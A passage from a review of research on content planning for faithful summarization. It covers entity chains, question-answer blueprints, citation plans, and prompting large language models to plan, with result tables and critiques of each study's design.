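To find out which features of a chain matter, Huot and colleagues changed the chains used in training and measured the results from English into all four languages. They also gave oracle chains, taken from the human-written summaries, to the standard model.

| Chain | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.56 | 41.77 | – |
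| Names in both languages | 38.30 | 47.39 | 0.40 |
| Source-language names only | 38.14 | 47.72 | 0.41 |
| Target-language names only | 37.97 | 47.37 | 0.40 |
| Entities shuffled | 38.01 | 46.25 | 0.40 |
| 20% of entities removed | 38.34 | 47.46 | 0.33 |
| Oracle chain | 48.28 | 40.83 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the entities lowered entailment by only 1.1 points and kept about 80% of the gain over the model without chains. Huot and colleagues concluded that the order of entities matters little. Source-language names alone did just as well on entailment, so the paired names that give the method its "bridge" also made hardly any difference.

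The oracle chain had a much larger effect, raising ROUGE-L by ten points but lowering entailment by 6.6, to slightly below the model with no chain. Wikipedia's opening paragraphs often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. In an earlier check of XWikis, native speakers found that the article supported only 60% to 78% of the sentences in these paragraphs, depending on the language pair. A chain taken from such a paragraph leads the model to write about things the document does not support. Changing which entities are in the chain therefore affected faithfulness far more than changing their order. In the Leahy summaries, too, reordering "Walsall" and "Falkirk" changed the wording but kept the facts.

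However, the chain does not have to be complete. Removing 20% of the entities at random lowered entity F1 from 0.40 to 0.33 but left ROUGE-L and entailment almost unchanged. The model is then trained on summaries with names missing from their chains, so it may learn to add names of its own. The experiments did not test for this, but it would make the chain less useful for checking and editing.

They also don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right entities. No variant was trained on chains of unrelated entities, which would have shown whether the content of the list matters or whether practice at writing any list helps.

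The evidence about order is even weaker, because the scores barely measure it. The classifier scored each summary sentence separately, so a summary with confusingly ordered sentences could get the same entailment score as a clear one. Human raters could have noticed the difference, but they saw only summaries from the standard version of μPLAN.

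## From entity lists to question-answer plans and large language models

An entity chain such as "London | Sadiq Khan" does not show what the summary will say about London or Khan. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2023), Narayan, Lapata and seven colleagues replaced the entities with a "blueprint" of question-answer pairs. To make the false claim about Khan, a model would have to plan something like "Who is a former mayor of London? Sadiq Khan", and a reader could spot the mistake in the plan.

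The idea draws on Questions Under Discussion, a linguistic theory in which each part of a text answers a question, usually an unstated one.

### Making a blueprint

As with entity chains, a program makes the training plans from human-written summaries. The paper's example is a summary about the Shelby Mustang, a high-performance version of the Ford Mustang. Shelby American built it from 1965 to 1968, and Ford from 1969 to 1970.

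The program picks out possible answers in the summary, such as "Ford" and "1965 to 1968", and a question-generation model deliberately writes more questions for them than needed. A second model then answers each question from the summary, and the program discards the pair if the two answers differ. For example, if the generator had paired "1970" with a question about when Shelby American stopped building the car, the second model should answer 1968, and the program would discard the pair. A final filter removes pairs that repeat each other and favors questions about the new information in a sentence. One surviving pair asks who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970, with the answer "Ford".

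An entity chain for this summary would contain both companies and all four years. If the model swapped the two companies, the chain would list the same entries in a slightly different order, but the blueprint would contain a wrong answer.

Like chains, blueprints inherit unsupported facts from the human-written summaries, because the second model never checks an answer against the source document.

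### Three models and an untested comparison

Questions make a plan much longer than a list of names, so the team tried three ways of handling the extra length. The end-to-end model writes the whole blueprint and then the summary. The multitask model writes only the answers before the summary, and learns to produce the matching questions as a separate task. The iterative model writes the question-answer pairs for one sentence, then that sentence, then the pairs for the next.

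The team compared these with LongT5, a Google model for long inputs, finetuned without a plan. They used AQuaMuSe (answers to search queries, drawn from several web pages), WikiCatSum (openings of Wikipedia articles) and SummScreen (recaps of television episodes). These are the entailment scores:

| Dataset | LongT5, no plan | Iterative blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 82.52 | 84.77 |
| WikiCatSum | 56.11 | 64.37 |
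| SummScreen | 8.40 | 20.84 |

The gain was largest where the model without a plan did worst. Even so, a score of about 21 on SummScreen means that the classifier found little support for most of the recaps' content. On AQuaMuSe, where the gain was small, human raters ranked LongT5's summaries highest for overall quality.

Narayan, Lapata and colleagues say that blueprints work better than entity chains, but their result tables contain no entity-chain system. The closest is the multitask model, which plans with answers alone. It scored 52.09 on WikiCatSum, four points below LongT5 with no plan. This hints that the questions matter, but the answers include ordinary noun phrases as well as names and dates, and the multitask model also had a second task to learn. A direct test would train the same model on the same data with each kind of plan.

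### Editing the questions

The team also adapted drop-prompt to blueprints. A program deletes every question-answer pair whose answer does not appear in the input, and the model writes the summary from the remaining pairs. This improved faithfulness further, but an answer can appear in the input and still be wrong for the question.

*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023), which Lapata co-wrote, gives an example of this from a browser demonstration. A user asks why the sky is blue, the system retrieves web pages, and the model writes a blueprint and a summary. The first question-answer pair in the blueprint is wrong, but it reads well and its answer occurs in the pages, so an automatic filter would probably keep it. A person who notices the error can click to remove the pair, and the new summary no longer contains the mistake.

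Users can also add their own questions. Since they may not know the answers, the team trained another version whose plans contain only questions. In the demonstration, users can remove items from the end-to-end and question-only plans. The iterative model, which produced the scores above, has no complete plan to edit before it starts writing.

The paper shows several edits that worked but leaves a quantitative study of human editing to future work. It also assumes that a user can recognize a wrong answer, which is harder when the topic is unfamiliar.

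Lapata presented blueprints at the Text2Story workshop in Glasgow on 24 March 2024. Her slides, *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, start with the "blackbox nature" of text generation, turn to Questions Under Discussion, and then introduce blueprints as content plans. They emphasize seeing what a model is about to write, as Narayan's earlier talks did for planning in general.

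The second half of the talk applies the same plans to stories about a sequence of pictures. Text2Story's *Call for papers* lists the talk under that subject, and the talk's abstract reports stories that were more coherent, interesting and natural. These goals differ from faithfulness, because a good story may invent things the pictures do not show.

### Plans that lead to citations

A question can also connect a sentence to its source. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, including Lapata, trained LongT5 to answer search queries from ten retrieved passages and to cite the passages it used. The plan has one question for each sentence of the response but doesn't answer those questions, so it contains no facts to look up, and a reader can only check whether the cited passage answers the question.

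In one version the model writes the questions itself. In another, a program first attaches five questions to every input passage, and the model copies the ones it wants into its plan. The team tested both on AQuaMuSe against a model that cites without planning:

| Model with citations | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Citation score, classifier | Sentences fully supported, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
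| No plan | 63.72 | 86.73 | 72.64 | 46.91% |
| Model writes the questions | 63.49 | 88.05 | 74.16 | 49.41% |
| Model copies the questions | 72.98 | 88.01 | 74.35 | 58.28% |

The classifier's citation score, the share of cited sentences that the cited passages support, rose by less than two points with either plan. Human raters, who judged answers to 50 queries, saw a clear difference only for copied questions, which was statistically significant. They were also much stricter than the classifier, finding that even in the best system, 36.9% of sentences had no support in the passages cited.

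Copying helped most, but the model that copies also receives fifty extra questions that point to the content of the passages. The experiment has no model that receives these questions without writing a plan, so some of the 9-point gain in ROUGE-L and the better citations may come from the extra input.

Each copied question belongs to a known passage, so it can be used to cite that passage. When Fierro and colleagues used these links instead of written citations, the citation score fell from 74.35 to 63.79. A sentence often needed support from a passage other than the one its question came from, so the plan was an imperfect record of the content's sources.

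The team then took the model that writes its own questions and tested it on ALCE, a collection of question-answering tests it had not trained on. Raters found 88.11% of its sentences fully supported by their citations, compared with 76.51% for ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) and 43.97% for Vicuna-13B. But its answers were correct less often than ChatGPT's, with an average score of 17.3 against 24.4.

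This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of planning, because it includes no LongT5 model trained to cite without a plan. Fierro and colleagues suspect that training on text with citations explains the advantage.

### Do large language models still need a plan?

Four days before the Glasgow talk, Lapata gave a keynote at the EACL conference called "Prompting is not all you need!" In the abstract, published in EACL's *Invited Speakers*, she argued that smaller specialist models can be more efficient and easier to explain than a large general one, and that researchers should stop using large models for work that smaller ones do better. Her examples were opinion summarization and the translation of sentences into formal representations across languages, but the argument also applies to blueprint models. Since then, most people who want a summary have asked a general model for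 one, so it matters whether a written plan still helps when a general model writes the summary.

General models have not made the original problem disappear, at least at the small end. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small open models write summaries and used GPT-4o to mark anything inconsistent with the source. Their counts give these shares of summaries with at least one error:

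| Model | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| SmolLM2-1.7b | 55% | 52% | 56% |
| OLMo2-7b | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 17% | 30% | 25% |

The largest of these has eight billion parameters, so the figures are not direct evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They also can't be compared with the 73% to 79% that Maynez and colleagues found on XSum in 2020. Human annotators produced the older figures, and the older systems were trained on XSum's own summaries, while the newer ones were prompted.

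An entity chain would not catch some of the remaining errors. In one SAMSum chat, Pam has no time to collect balloons for a birthday, so Robert offers to do it and asks her to text the address. In one model's summary, Robert helped "by providing the address of the store". A plan with the question "Who provides the address?" would at least make the error visible.

### Asking a model to plan first

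Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether planning helps when a model is prompted to plan rather than trained to. They ran GPT-4.1 on 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including news, chats, scientific papers and book chapters.

In their planning method, the model first writes down the document's domain, the summary's goal, audience, style and length, and three to five categories of information to cover. This plan differs a good deal from an entity chain because it might list a category such as "key events" but need not contain any names or dates that someone could check. A separate question-answer method is closer to a blueprint. The model writes four to eight questions about the document, answers them from it, and then writes the summary from the answers and the document.

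SummaC and AlignScore are two automatic measures of how well a source supports a summary. Yuan and Zhang ran each method with no example summaries in the prompt and again with two:

| Method, GPT-4.1 | SummaC, no examples | AlignScore, no examples | SummaC, two examples | AlignScore, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 34.13 | 72.18 | 35.27 | 57.58 |
| Plan first | 29.51 | 60.27 | 29.85 | 60.57 |
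| Questions and answers first | 32.11 | 62.06 | 31.95 | 62.67 |

Planning first scored lower than the plain prompt on SummaC for all eight datasets, with or without examples. On AlignScore, it scored twelve points lower without examples and three points higher with them.

The twelve-point loss is hard to trust. About three quarters of it comes from CNN/DailyMail, where the plain prompt scored 83.49 and the plan scored 10.86. Another method, which generates several summaries with the same plain prompt and has a model pick the best, scored only 6.39 on those articles. Summaries from one prompt can hardly differ that much in faithfulness, so the scoring probably went wrong. Without CNN/DailyMail, the average loss from planning is about three points.

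The SummaC result is more consistent, but it may partly reflect wording. Summaries written from a plan used more words that were not in the source (67% against 61%), and Yuan and Zhang found that summaries with more such words tended to score lower on SummaC. Human ratings could have settled this, but the two raters did not judge either planning method. An AI judge gave the plan and the plain prompt almost identical faithfulness scores, 4.98 and 4.97 out of 5, but it gave nearly everything full marks, including systems that the human raters scored between 3.98 and 4.42.

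Chain-of-thought prompting for news was the method closest in content to an entity chain. The model is instructed to identify the important people, organizations, places, dates and events before writing, but not to output the list, so users cannot inspect or edit it. The method's effect on faithfulness is unclear because its scores in the tables are identical with and without examples on all eight datasets, which looks like a copying mistake.

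Newer models also reason at length before they answer, without any instruction to plan. In the tests without examples, GPT-5 had the highest average scores on both faithfulness measures. Human raters gave it 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 4.22 for GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt. But when Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort on three of the datasets, its faithfulness scores fell.

### Planning with sentences from the source

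A more concrete plan did better in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), where models pick out about 30 important sentences and then write a summary based on them. The authors work at Edinburgh, but Lapata is not one of them. Unlike an entity chain, this plan contains whole statements, so it preserves who did what. It is also far longer, and the model may reword the sentences it selects, for example by turning a remark in a meeting into a short statement. A program therefore cannot always check the plan by searching the source for the same words.

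The team compared this with direct prompting and with two other kinds of preparation. In one, the model answers a set of guiding questions about entities and events before summarizing. In the other, LexRank, an algorithm from 2004, selects the sentences. On GovReport, a set of long US government reports, the results were:

| Method | SummaC, Llama3.1-8B | SummaC, Qwen3-8B | SummaC, Qwen3-32B | FactScore, Llama3.1-8B | FactScore, Qwen3-8B | FactScore, Qwen3-32B |
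|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 53.48 | 47.97 | 48.14 | 78.80 | 89.99 | 90.33 |
| Guiding questions | 50.53 | 43.92 | 43.48 | 86.27 | 90.14 | 89.96 |
| LexRank sentences | 64.24 | 59.02 | 56.19 | 77.13 | 88.65 | 87.67 |
| Model's own sentences | 65.68 | 65.73 | 60.82 | 83.38 | 91.07 | 89.98 |

Source sentences selected by the model itself raised SummaC scores by 12 to 18 points. Sentences selected by LexRank achieved most of that gain without any planning by the language model, so much of the benefit on this measure comes from giving the model selected source sentences, whichever method selects them.

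The differences are smaller on FactScore, which here splits a summary into small claims and uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether the source supports each one. LexRank's sentences lowered FactScore for all three models. The models' own sentences raised it by almost five points for Llama and one for the smaller Qwen, and left it about the same for the larger Qwen. The guiding questions, the nearest thing here to a blueprint, lowered SummaC for all three models but gave Llama its best FactScore in the table. Whether question-answer planning appears to help could therefore depend on which measure a researcher reports.

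On QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts with questions about them, using sentences the models chose themselves left SummaC almost unchanged but raised FactScore by three to five points. The method also worked better when the model chose the sentences and wrote the summary in separate steps. When Qwen3-8B did both in a single response, its SummaC score on GovReport was 46.54, slightly below its score with direct prompting. FROST and the end-to-end blueprint model also write the plan and text in one pass, but unlike these models, they were trained to follow their plans.

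### Using the plan to search

The plans described so far, including entity chains, organize information already in the model's input. In *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (2024), Godbole and colleagues use a plan to retrieve missing information. A language model plans a biography or a description of an event, turns the plan into search queries, and uses the retrieved facts to write the final text.

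Keeping unanswerable queries and marking them as such reduced unsupported text. Drop-prompt, by contrast, gives the decoder no sign that anything is missing. In the Leahy summaries, the models trained on filtered data added an "undisclosed fee" that was not in the chain. A plan that included the question "What was the fee?", marked as unanswerable, might have prevented this, although the 2024 experiments covered biographies and events, not news summaries.
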